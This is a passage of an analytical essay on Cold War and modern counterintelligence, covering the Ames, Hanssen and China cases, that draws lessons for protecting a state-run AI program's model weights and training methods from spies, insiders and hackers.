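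Polyakov's case also shows how easily a known mole can be blamed for exposures he may not have caused. Ames confessed to betraying nearly every Soviet agent he knew about, so he is a possible cause of almost any exposure after April 1985. His confession establishes that the KGB received the names, but the KGB might have caught some of those agents without them. A service that can blame Ames has less reason to check whether a careless case officer or an alert Soviet watcher was responsible.

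Russian records could correct some of this, but they are biased too. Orleans shows that the KGB deliberately credited its surveillance with arrests that Ames had made possible, and officers of the Second Chief Directorate who later wrote memoirs had professional reasons to repeat the story. Officers who had handled moles had reason to credit the moles instead. According to a Russian account on Espionage History Archive, Soviet counterintelligence arrested seven American agents in 1985. The Soviets caught five of the men in the table that year, so if the figure is right, the table is missing only two. That suggests few arrests of American agents in 1985 remain secret, unless the Russian author took his figure from Western books.

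The KGB kept central records of people it considered traitors. In July 1972 Artush Hovanesyan, a young KGB officer, walked from Armenia into Turkey with his wife and a top-secret KGB book dated 1969. Riehle's *The “KGB Wanted List” and the Evolving Soviet Pursuit of Defectors* says the book listed people the KGB was seeking around the world, including agents of foreign intelligence services and "traitors to the homeland". The KGB did not write it to impress the public or deceive the CIA. But the book lists people the KGB still wanted to find, so it cannot supply the missing cases of spies the KGB had already caught.

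The most useful Russian evidence would be the KGB's investigation files, particularly the records of when and why it opened each case. If the KGB opened its case on Gordievsky before April 16, 1985, Ames could not have been the first to betray him.

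## Whether the pattern holds for other services

American investigators had to find the Soviet spy who had betrayed their agents from among thousands of employees, without the KGB's informers or its power to hold a suspect for months. If they also depended on sources inside the opposing service, then the KGB's reliance on moles was a feature of counterintelligence in general and had little to do with the Soviet Union being a closed state.

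### Howard and the defector

Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer, gave the CIA a code name and a few facts about a former employee, which was enough to identify Edward Lee Howard. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a presidential advisory board later found that senior CIA officers had misread or ignored signs that Howard was a serious problem. But nobody treated those signs as evidence of espionage until Yurchenko said that Moscow had a source who had worked for the CIA.

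Yurchenko also described a former employee of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The FBI had an old recording of a man telephoning the Soviet embassy, and former colleagues recognised the voice as Ronald Pelton's. Yurchenko's lead to Howard was equally good, but Pelton, unlike Howard, corroborated the lead against him by talking to the FBI. A court convicted Pelton in 1986, largely on his own admissions.

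Yurchenko went back to Moscow after three months, so some people suspected that the KGB had sent him. Howard and Pelton had both lost their access to secrets, so the KGB could have given them up with little loss to make him credible and protect Ames. No public evidence proves this. In any case, the Americans could check what he told them, and his leads to both men were correct.

### Ames and the bank records

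The search for Ames began with the lost agents. Between 1986 and 1988, CIA and FBI investigators held eight conferences on the losses, but the CIA did not give the FBI free access to its operational files. After the first conference, one CIA participant warned the head of the Soviet division that the FBI was curious and asked how far the agency should "open ourselves up" to the bureau.

Looking for people with problems produced too many suspects. One CIA investigator tried to find out whether the KGB had a source in a particular CIA office. By October 1988 he had reviewed ninety employees and found ten suspects, but he reported that so many staff had personal problems that "no one stands out". He also investigated a Soviet division employee for a year because the employee had trouble with polygraph tests and spent far more than a CIA salary. The money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance.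 That may have made Ames's story about his wife's rich family sound more believable.

Information from opposing services often hindered investigations. In the spring of 1990, a few months after a colleague had reported Ames's unexplained wealth, the CIA sent the same investigator abroad to question a source about the suspect office. In June it sent him to Europe to assess information from newly opened East German intelligence files. In August a defector said that the KGB had recruited an officer of the Soviet division in the mid-1970s, a man with expensive tastes who had served in Moscow. His claim seemed to match old FBI leads, and investigators pursued it for more than a year before judging it unreliable.

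In October 1991, a CIA officer abroad passed on a report, supposedly from a KGB officer, that a Soviet-born mole was still active in the agency. The CIA concluded that its officer had probably invented the story for money or promotion, and he resigned.

Progress came from a joint unit of two CIA and two FBI employees, which began work in the summer of 1991. It listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and picked 29 for priority attention. Its members admitted that they made this selection more by judgment than by a strict method. The CIA members knew many of the people listed and relied partly on instinct, while the FBI members relied mainly on who had had access. Ames was on every member's list, though some suspected other people more.

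Sandy Grimes, who had worked on Dmitri Polyakov's case, compiled a detailed chronology of Ames's activities. The unit made no chronology for the other 28 suspects, and it examined only Ames's finances. It singled him out because of the colleague's tip, since his access alone would not have distinguished him from dozens of others.

The unit interviewed Ames in November 1991, supposedly about office routine. He mentioned twice that he had once left his safe open, with case chronologies and the combinations of other safes inside. He was probably offering another explanation for the losses, but his remarks made the investigators more suspicious.

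In June 1992 the CIA asked Ames's banks and credit card companies for his records. CIA security officials later said they had not known that federal law allowed such requests when they reviewed Ames in 1990. The records showed that he and his wife were charging up to $30,000 a month to their cards and that hundreds of thousands of dollars had passed through his accounts.

That August, Grimes compared the deposits with the chronology. Ames had deposited large amounts of cash, usually on the next business day, after several of his meetings in 1985 and 1986 with Sergey Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat who carried his documents and money. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General points out that investigators could have found this match in existing records in 1987 or 1988.

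A rough calculation shows why even a few matches would have been hard to dismiss as coincidence. Ames met Chuvakhin at least fourteen times in about 300 business days. If his deposits were unrelated to the meetings, each would have had about a 5 percent chance of falling on the business day after one, and the chance of three all doing so would have been about one in ten thousand. Three is only an example, since the published accounts give the number only as "several".

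Ames's wealth alone had been much weaker evidence, because it could have come from his wife's family. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá had reported that the family was well connected and had donated land worth several million dollars for a sports ground. Ames's money could also have come from another crime, such as smuggling drugs or emeralds. But neither source would explain why the cash arrived just after his lunches with a Soviet diplomat.

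The joint unit's final report, in March 1993, listed Ames among some forty people with access to the lost cases but did not single him out. The FBI then opened an investigation and used the methods the KGB used in Moscow. It tapped his telephone, put a tracking device in his car and searched his office and home. His rubbish contained a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá and a printer ribbon with text he had written for the Russians. His home computer held notes on dead drops and payments.

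American surveillance, like the KGB's, worked best once the watchers knew whom to suspect. Even while watching Ames, though, the FBI never got tangible evidence of him meeting his handlers. It arrested him on February 21, 1994, because he was about to travel to Moscow for the CIA and it could not postpone the trip again without alarming him.

It is unclear whether a source in Moscow also helped. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1994 report doesn't mention one, but a public report would have had good reason to omit a source who was still in Russia. The KGB officer Alexander Zaporozhsky reportedly gave hints that may have encouraged the investigators to keep looking, but those hints would not have distinguished Ames from the others on the list. The colleague's tip, the chronology and the bank records are enough to explain how the CIA found him, so his case is the best American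 example of catching a spy without penetrating the service he worked for. He was arrested more than four years after the tip.

### Hanssen and the wrong suspect

After 1994 the FBI looked for another mole, reportedly more damaging than Ames. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the FBI decided early that the mole worked for the CIA and concentrated on one officer there. That officer, a counterintelligence specialist named Brian Kelley, was innocent.

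The Inspector General's office found the initial choice of Kelley as a suspect understandable, given what the FBI knew, but the FBI erred in what it did next. A long investigation produced no conclusive evidence of espionage, yet the squad took his ambiguous behaviour as a sign of guilt and believed it had chosen him by an objective, scientific process. The FBI sent the Justice Department a seventy-page report describing him as a major KGB mole, and asked whether he could be prosecuted. The report did not mention that several senior FBI managers doubted he was the right man.

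The CIA suspended Kelley for more than a year, and investigators questioned members of his family. The FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search, although it had information suggesting that the mole might be one of them. The CIA had been just as slow to suspect its own officers in 1986.

Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's computer system in the spring of 1999 and learned the CIA suspect's real name within a day. He later said he decided to warn the Russians to "save" the man, and that the case gave him the excitement he craved. Russian intelligence now had a source who could tell it that the investigators looking for its mole suspected the wrong man.

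In late 2000 the FBI received information that identified Hanssen. The public version of the Inspector General's findings omits its source. In *Spy* (2002), the American journalist David Wise reports that the FBI paid a former KGB officer about $7 million for material from Hanssen's KGB file. The file did not name him, but it included a recording of a 1986 telephone call and a plastic bag he had used to wrap documents. FBI staff expected to hear Kelley on the tape but recognised Hanssen's voice, and the bag had Hanssen's fingerprints on it.

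Hanssen had stayed anonymous, but someone brought out physical evidence that identified him. The FBI arrested him the following February, just after he left a package for the Russians.

The Inspector General's office recommended that the FBI put more effort into recruiting officers of hostile services who were likely to know about moles. It also concluded that a routine check of Hanssen's computer searches would have marked him as worth investigating. No one made that check, and the FBI's neglect of its own security left it more dependent on sources in Moscow than it needed to be.

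Sources from the opposing service therefore supplied the decisive lead to Howard and Hanssen, but probably not to Ames. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and both agencies were unusually reluctant to suspect their own staff. But the cases do show that open states can also depend on penetration. The United States had a free press, independent courts and detailed bank records, yet it needed KGB officers to find two of its three worst traitors of the period.

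### Angleton's search without a good source

James Angleton's hunt for a mole in the CIA also started with a Soviet source, Anatoli Golitsyn, who defected in 1961 but could not name the mole. According to Wise's *Molehunt* (1992), Golitsyn said that the mole's code name was "Sasha", that he had a Slavic background and had served in Germany, and that his surname began with K.

The description was a poor basis for a search because it matched several loyal people and any of its details might have been wrong. Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had served in Germany and whose father had once used the name Klibanski, fit it well enough for the agency to force him out in 1963. He was innocent, and Congress later allowed the CIA to compensate him and other officers whose careers the hunt had damaged.

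Golitsyn's warnings about false defectors also harmed Yuri Nosenko, who defected in 1964. The CIA held him in isolation for more than three years while it tried to make him confess that the KGB had sent him. *Of Moles and Molehunters*, written by a former colleague of Angleton who disagreed with him, dates Golitsyn's influence on Western counterintelligence from about 1962 to 1975.

A theory that treats contrary evidence as deception is very hard to disprove. Clare Petty, a member of Angleton's staff who had accepted his theories, eventually concluded that Angleton himself was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent.

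In Britain, suspicion fell on Sir Roger Hollis, a former head of MI5. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, told Parliament in 1981 that an investigation had found the charge false. Michel Goleniewski, a defector who had helped MI5 catch several Soviet agents, told the writer Edward Jay Epstein that those agents would somehow have escaped if the KGB had controlled the head of MI5. This argument is not conclusive, because a service might sacrifice some spies to protect a better one. But unlike a list of suspicious traits, it is based on what a mole in that position would probably have done.

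The hunt also did damage after Angleton's dismissal in 1974. Orleans quotes Paul Redmond, later the CIA's head of counterintelligence, as saying that the reaction against Angleton's methods destroyed counterintelligence at the agency. Officers then refused to believe that their own agents might be under hostile control, particularly when their promotions depended on those agents. Real spies went undetected, and the other side controlled a growing number of cases.

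A vague or mistaken lead can do more harm than no lead, because a service that trusts it may ruin loyal officers and reject genuine agents, as well as fail to find its mole. Golitsyn differed from Yurchenko mainly in how precise his information was and how easily the CIA could check it.

### East German and Cuban double agents

The East German and Cuban services benefited especially from the CIA's weakness. Orleans names them, along with the Soviets, as the services whose double agents "badly burned the agency" in the 1980s. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, goes further in *Doubles Troubles* (2016), arguing that communist services used double agents to deceive the CIA on a very large scale and that the agency has never faced up to the failure.

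Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service for more than three decades, claimed in his memoirs that by the late 1980s the CIA had no genuine agents in East Germany. He wrote that all its supposed agents had either changed sides or worked for East Germany from the start. The evidence on Cuba comes largely from Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in Vienna in June 1987. He told the CIA that Havana had controlled several dozen of the agency's Cuban agents, nearly all it thought it had. Cuban television soon showed secretly filmed footage of CIA officers leaving equipment and money for these agents.

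A state can achieve this without a mole. It can send out loyal citizens who seem to have access to secrets, and tell people who travel abroad to report any approach by a foreigner and then play along. A large surveillance apparatus makes this easier. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff in 1989 for a population of 16 million, and even more informers. An East German whom the CIA approached had to consider that the Stasi might be testing his loyalty, so reporting the approach was the safe choice.

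Sending many false volunteers also makes the real ones harder to recognise. As an invented example, suppose 100 people offer to spy for the CIA and 90 of them are false. The CIA's checks are fairly good, so it accepts 8 of the 10 genuine volunteers and only 27 of the 90 false ones. Of its 35 new agents, 27, or 77 percent, work for the other side. A service can therefore reject most false volunteers and still end up with mostly double agents.

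The best remedy would have been a source inside the Stasi or Cuban intelligence. Redmond writes that, in general, a service without such a source must judge an agent in a closed country by the value of his reports, whether other sources confirm them, and how the case began. But if all the agents are doubles, they can confirm one another's lies. The CIA's lack of a mole in their services helped the East Germans and Cubans, who may not have needed one in the CIA. The CIA learned how badly Cuba had deceived it only when a Cuban officer defected.

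The claim that every agent was false needs some caution. Wolf had an obvious interest in making it, and his service destroyed most of its files in 1990. His total would also leave out any genuine spy he never discovered. One of his officers, Werner Stiller, spied for West Germany before escaping in January 1979, which shows that Wolf's service could miss a traitor in its own ranks. Aspillaga had less reason to boast, but he too could report only the cases he had heard of.

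Neither country relied on double agents alone. Klaus Kuron, whose job in West Germany's domestic security service was to counter East German spies, sold secrets to East Berlin during the 1980s. Gabriele Gast, a senior analyst in West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had worked for Wolf since before she joined it. Both could have warned East Germany about Western operations, including some involving the Americans. Cuba had Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency from 1985 until her arrest in 2001, but many of the Cuban double agents had started years before she did.

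These cases weaken any general rule that closed states need moles to defeat foreign spies. They do not contradict the narrower claim about how the KGB found genuine spies, because most of the Cuban and East German agents were loyal to their own governments. In these countries, surveillance and the fear of it probably did more to prevent espionage than to detect it.

### The CIA's losses in China

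Between late 2010 and the end of 2012, China destroyed much of the CIA's network there. In *Killing C.I.A. Informants, China Crippled U.S. Spying Operations* (2017), the New York Times reported that the Chinese had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the agency's sources, of whom at least a dozen were killed. Former officials told Foreign Policy in 2018 that the number killed was closer to thirty. These figures come from unnamed officials, and neither government has published a list. The losses were similar in speed to those of 1985 and 1986, and American investigators again disagreed about whether a mole or a technical failure was responsible.

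The suspected mole was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who had left the CIA in 2007 and moved to Hong Kong. According to American prosecutors, two Chinese intelligence officers offered him $100,000 in April 2010 and promised to take care of him for life in return for secrets. Hundreds of thousands of dollars then went into his bank account. When the FBI secretly searched his hotel room in Hawaii in 2012, it found handwritten notes with the real names of CIA sources and details of meeting places.

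The timing fits, since the first known losses came within months of the offer. In 2019 Lee pleaded guilty to conspiring to give defence secrets to China, and a judge sentenced him to nineteen years in prison. But his guilty plea did not establish that he had handed over the names in his notes or caused any agent's death. His lawyers denied that he had passed on any secrets. Like Howard, he was a former employee, so he could not easily have identified sources the CIA recruited after he left in 2007.

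A faulty communications system could explain those cases better. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) describes an internet-based system that the CIA had used in the Middle East and then brought to China, where the authorities were much better at monitoring the internet. The agency gave new sources a temporary version in case they turned out to be double agents. This version was meant to be separate from the system that trusted agents used, but an error connected the two, so someone who broke into the first could find a way into the second.

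If that account is right, China might have needed only a single false volunteer, or dangle. It could have sent him to the CIA, studied the system he received, and used it to find genuine agents. Iran broke up a CIA network at about the same time, and Yahoo News reported in 2018 that the Iranians had found similar CIA websites after a double agent showed them one. In 2022 researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital surveillance, identified 885 websites that they believed the CIA had used to communicate with agents. This is strong evidence that a capable opponent could have found the system without a mole, though it does not prove that China did.

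Both explanations could be true. Lee could have given the Chinese a few names, and they could have discovered how the CIA communicated with those people by watching them. Or they could have broken into the system first and used Lee to confirm what they found. Either a mole or a technical intrusion would have given China secrets from inside the CIA's operations, so the first lead probably came from penetration in the broad sense. Ordinary surveillance may also have contributed. Some investigators blamed CIA officers for carelessly reusing routes and meeting places. The public evidence does not show how much each cause contributed.

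### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

A service can also protect its spies by learning whom its opponent is watching. Hanssen did this for the Russians when he searched the FBI's computers. Chinese hackers may have found a way to do it from abroad.

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a group known as Salt Typhoon, which American officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several US telecommunications companies. The hackers had apparently reached the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by such orders. They had also stolen many customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

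A list of tapped telephone numbers would be very useful to a counterintelligence service. The service could tell any of its agents in the United States whose number was on the list to stop work or leave the country, and could be more confident that its other agents there were safe. It could also feed false information to the FBI through a telephone it knew the bureau was tapping.

In 2013 the Washington Post reported that Chinese hackers who broke into Google several years earlier had gained access to a database of American surveillance orders. Former officials thought the hackers might have been trying to find out which Chinese agents the United States had identified.

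Salt Typhoon was larger than American officials first disclosed. In August 2025 the United States and a dozen other countries issued a joint warning about the campaign, and the FBI said it had affected at least 200 American companies and reached some 80 countries. But there is no public proof that China has used the wiretap data to rescue an agent or identify an American source. A wiretap list would mostly reveal people the FBI suspected, not Chinese officials secretly helping the CIA. To find those officials, China would have to combine the stolen call records with other information, such as by looking for unexplained contacts between its own officials and Americans it believed to be intelligence officers.

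## What this implies for a state-run AI program

A government that ran its own advanced AI program would have to protect its model weights, training methods, plans and the identities of its key staff. A rival with the weights would have the finished model, and the training methods would help it build the next one. The rival could use the plans to judge how much time it had to catch up, and a list of key staff to choose whom to try to recruit.

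A foreign intelligence service could recruit one of the program's employees or accept one who volunteers. Staff could also leak secrets to the press or take them to a new employer. Hackers could break into the program's computers without meeting anyone who works there.

Recruiters no longer have to meet their targets either. Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* summarises a video in which Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, says that foreign officers pose online as consulting companies, ask for something harmless such as a research paper, and then work up to confidential information. Other foreign operatives use stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. An employee who thinks he is helping a consultant may not realise he is spying, so fear of punishment would do little to stop him.

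### The argument from the Soviet record

The Soviet cases suggest the following argument:

1. The KGB found many Western agents because it had sources inside the services that ran them.
2. A foreign service that stole AI secrets would also know who its agents were, so a source inside that service could identify them.
3. The government running the AI program could obtain such a source and would act on what it learned.
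4. Watching the program's own staff would expose fewer of these agents.

If all this is true, a state-run AI program's protection against spies depends heavily on its government's foreign intelligence, and less on how closely the program watches its own staff.

The evidence about the KGB shows that penetrating an intelligence service can destroy a network of well-hidden agents. But the clearest cases of exposure by a mole all depend on Ames, so we cannot conclude from them that states usually find spies this way.

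The argument also assumes that a foreign intelligence service directs the thief, but Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, may not have worked for one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was secretly working with two technology companies in Beijing, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, in what the FBI called the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

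Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage part of the verdict in August. He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

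If Ding was working mainly for himself, Chinese intelligence may have had no file on him, in which case an American source in Beijing could not have supplied his name. The judge ruled only on what prosecutors had proved, so Ding may have had official contacts that never came to light. But people who steal secrets to start a company or impress a new employer can do serious damage without being anyone's agent.

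In a more recent case, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on September 30, 2026. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that they found it during a security sweep. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, planted it. They say that a chatbot account associated with his spouse had been used to ask how to build and hide such a device.

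The conference room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that other cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September. Tom's Guide reports that on October 5 a camera showed him going back and looking behind the television. That day OpenAI staff found a similar recorder, along with his wallet, in a bag he had left in another room. The FBI arrested him four days later.

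The company found the first lead through its own search, and much of the corroboration came from its cameras and the second recorder. Alfozan has not stood trial, and the only charge against him is illegally intercepting conversations. He is a Saudi national, and his lawyer denies any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

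As publicly described, neither case began with a source in a foreign service. That counts against the argument, but two cases are very few, and public prosecutions would probably understate what foreign sources contribute, as Soviet trial records did. A government that learned of a thief from a spy in Beijing or Moscow would try to protect the spy's identity, as the KGB protected Ames's. It might let the company find the evidence, or charge the thief with a lesser crime to avoid questions in court about how it learned of the theft. Nothing suggests that this happened at OpenAI or Google.

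A government that wanted a source inside a rival intelligence service could not count on having one in time to catch a spy. The FBI obtained the file that identified Hanssen 21 years after he first approached the GRU. An AI program's most important secrets might matter for only a few years, and the program would have to protect them whether or not its government had such a source.

The weakest part of the argument is its conclusion that watching the staff matters less. The KGB had its moles in addition to one of the largest surveillance systems in the world, so a thousand more watchers in Moscow might have found nobody. But a company that keeps no record of who copies its files could learn a lot from starting one. The share of spies that each method caught in the Soviet Union does not show where an AI program should spend its next dollar.

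An AI program would also have fewer people to watch. The KGB had to consider every Soviet official with secrets to sell, while a program might give at most a few hundred employees access to its weights and could log every time one of them opened a sensitive file. But such checks have limits. *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (Axios, 2024) reports that Google had invested in counter-espionage for years, yet Ding still copied files for about a year. Brandon Pugh, a security specialist at the R Street Institute, told Axios that insiders are hard to catch without constant camera surveillance or searches at the door.

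A state that penetrates foreign intelligence services could find recruited insiders whom its AI program's own checks had missed. Some of them might otherwise go unnoticed for years. But the program would still need those checks, because many thieves would not appear in any foreign service's files.

### Secrets that a thief can copy once

The radar engineer Adolf Tolkachev supplied the CIA with secrets for six years. If the KGB had caught him halfway through, it would have protected the secrets he had not yet delivered. But a thief who copies an AI model's weights may need to succeed only once, and catching him the next day will not get them back.

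If a program takes six years on average to catch a spy, and his risk of being caught stays constant, the chance of catching him within *t* years is 1 − exp(−*t*/6). That is about 63 percent over six years, 15 percent over one year, and 1.4 percent over one month.

The rate is illustrative, because nobody has a reliable figure for how quickly an AI program would catch a spy. It roughly matches the length of Tolkachev's spying career, but the case of one Soviet engineer is not enough evidence to estimate the rate for an AI program.

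Suppose also that a thief needs one month to take the weights, and that only detection can stop him. He succeeds 98.6 percent of the time. If the program doubles its detection rate, he still succeeds 97.3 percent of the time. If it instead keeps the original rate and adds a control that blocks half of all attempts, such as requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights, he succeeds 49.3 percent of the time. To match that through detection alone, the program would have to catch spies about fifty times as fast.

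Prevention matters far more than detection for protecting model weights, because a tip from a foreign source could stop a theft only if it arrived in the short time between the thief's recruitment and the theft itself.

The calculation leaves out some factors that would help the program. A recruit might spend months gaining access to the weights, which would give investigators more time. Copying a very large file is also more conspicuous than photographing a document, so the risk of detection would probably jump during the transfer. But an alarm during the transfer is useful only if it can stop the copying, so it is a form of prevention too.

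Catching the thief afterwards would still have some value. He could not take the next model, and the government would know what its rival had. It might also have time to limit the rival's benefit, because running a stolen model on a large scale takes a lot of computing power. Feith's 2026 testimony to the US House intelligence committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" and says that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as China's best. But Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that thieves can use stolen AI code sooner than stolen chip designs, because they don't have to manufacture anything.

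Training methods are more like Tolkachev's documents. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, rather than held in a single file like weights. An employee can give some of it away in a short conversation or by letting someone see a screen. Even a program that locks up its weights cannot stop researchers from knowing how they built the model.

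A researcher who passed on new methods every month could be useful to a rival for years. Catching him after one year instead of six would keep five years of discoveries from the rival. Leaks of methods are also harder to prevent, because researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs. Foreign intelligence would therefore probably do more to protect a program's methods and plans than its weights. The alleged recordings at OpenAI would have exposed methods and plans, since the room was used for private discussions of research, business strategy and relations with the government.

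### Intruders a mole may know nothing about

Ames knew the CIA's agents, but he would have been a poor source on an operation to break into a Soviet computer, especially if the National Security Agency had run it. Similarly, a Chinese or Russian officer who told the Americans about recruited employees might know nothing about the hackers in another unit.

This makes a lack of warnings hard to interpret. If a good source in a foreign service says the service has no agent in the program, that may be reassuring about the staff, but it is almost no evidence that the network is secure. To be warned of an intrusion, the government would need a different source among the hackers, or access to their computers. The program would also need to look for signs of intrusion even if no warning came. Hackers like Salt Typhoon might even learn which agents the government already suspects.

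Intruders could attack a program's buildings and machines as well as steal its secrets. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a year of research by Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies AI security. Officials and data centre operators told its researchers about an attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre. They also described an attack on a component of a similar data centre that could have shut it down for months. Neither account names the company, so outsiders cannot check them.

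A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling leading American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the companies hid the source of their requests by using resellers and large numbers of subscriptions, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) notes that each country has accused the other of stealing its models' capabilities.

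A mole in a foreign intelligence service might never hear of such a campaign, because the companies run it themselves. A state-run program could refuse to sell access to its best model, a simple defence that a private developer lacks. Only officials and contractors could then question the model, and the program could limit and record what they asked.

### What AI security writers propose

Much of the published advice is about prevention. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, examines how attackers might steal a model. It identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author of the report. The RAND report estimates which of these attacks are feasible for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states, and defines five levels of security.

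According to a RAND newsletter, developers could immediately reduce the number of people with access to the weights, set up programs against insider threats, and hire outsiders to test their defences by imitating real attackers. None of these steps requires knowing who the spies are. Reducing access would help against a recruited employee, a dishonest one, and a hacker who had stolen an employee's password.

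RAND's 2026 study adapts this approach to training methods. It identifies 44 kinds of attack and again proposes five levels of security. The levels are meant to describe what protection would take, not to recommend it for every developer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could range from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

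A state would have to know a good deal about a rival's AI program to carry out such a threat at the right time. It would want sources among the rival's researchers, but they usually could not expose spies in the state's own program. A Chinese researcher secretly working for the CIA could describe his laboratory's latest model without knowing which American engineer was spying for China. He might still notice stolen American code in his laboratory, and investigators could then start by looking for people who had access to the original.

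Gladstone AI comes closest to proposing the KGB's approach. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), its report on what a government AI project would require, says the project should be part of "an offensive counterintelligence motion" from the start. But the stated aim is to disrupt adversaries' similar projects. That is closer to sabotage than to finding spies, although a government with sources inside a rival's intelligence service would be better at both.

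In the summer of 2025, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* drew on Gladstone's findings to argue that the leading AI companies were "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". If that was fair, the companies had many ordinary weaknesses to fix before they needed a spy in Beijing to improve their security.

Feith's testimony covers stolen weights, disloyal employees and distillation. He wants the government to share classified warnings with AI companies and to help them vet staff and investigate incidents. In return, companies would have to meet serious standards for monitoring and for access to their secrets. He does not propose penetrating the services that threaten the companies, but some of the most useful warnings would probably come from sources inside those services.

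The public proposals leave out running spies inside foreign intelligence services, but governments may still be doing it. Advice to private companies has little reason to discuss the method, because companies cannot lawfully use it. Officials who run such spies have good reason not to write about them.

### American and Chinese protection in 2026

The leading American AI developers are private companies, and the government mostly offers them help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff, testing defences and protecting data centres. The memorandum also directed intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. This could produce useful warnings, but the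 instruction covers foreign technology and policy and does not mention finding spies in American companies.

The companies train their own staff too. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. It has warned them about strangers who offer money or romance. In one scenario, a spy brings a child to a playground and befriends an employee who is there with their own child. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

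FBI Director Kash Patel said after Alfozan's arrest that protecting AI secrets was among the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But five people familiar with the matter told NPR that in many field offices the FBI had filled only 50 to 60 percent of its counterintelligence squad posts, because it had moved people to violent crime and immigration (*FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, 2026). The FBI called this false and said its counterintelligence task forces had grown to more than 1,500 people. That figure includes staff from other agencies and local police, so both statements could be partly true.

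China relies more on controlling the movements of its experts. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times) reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but extending the rule to private companies was unusual. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China began requiring approval for the spouses and children of some of these people. Separate rules that took effect on September 15 let the authorities bar anyone who may have endangered industrial or technological security from leaving the country.

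These controls resemble Soviet practice. Keeping an expert at home makes him harder to recruit, and keeping his family there when he travels gives him a strong reason to return. But Tolkachev reached the CIA without leaving Moscow. Travel rules also do nothing against hackers, and they may create resentment among the people with the most valuable secrets. Bloomberg has warned that the rules could make it harder for Chinese companies to keep staff, and that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers.

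### Whether nationalization would help

A government that took over a leading AI developer could have the developer's security staff work more closely with the people who receive warnings from abroad. A counterintelligence officer who heard that a foreign service had recruited "someone who works on training" could go through the list of employees with the program's security chief. If the developer were private, the officer might first have to decide how much he could tell the company and who there was allowed to hear it.

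State ownership would also let the government vet employees more strictly, with background checks, polygraph tests and regular financial disclosure. Financial disclosure might have deterred Hanssen, but polygraph tests missed Ames and caught Howard too late. Vetting helps most when it continues after hiring. A security startup executive interviewed for the Wall Street Journal's report criticized companies that check who someone is and then trust whatever he does afterwards.

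The government could also classify the program's methods. An employee who knowingly took classified documents home without permission would then be breaking the law even if prosecutors could not prove any foreign connection or show that each document contained a trade secret. Classification might have made Ding's case simpler, but it would not help much against someone who remembered a method and explained it to a friend.

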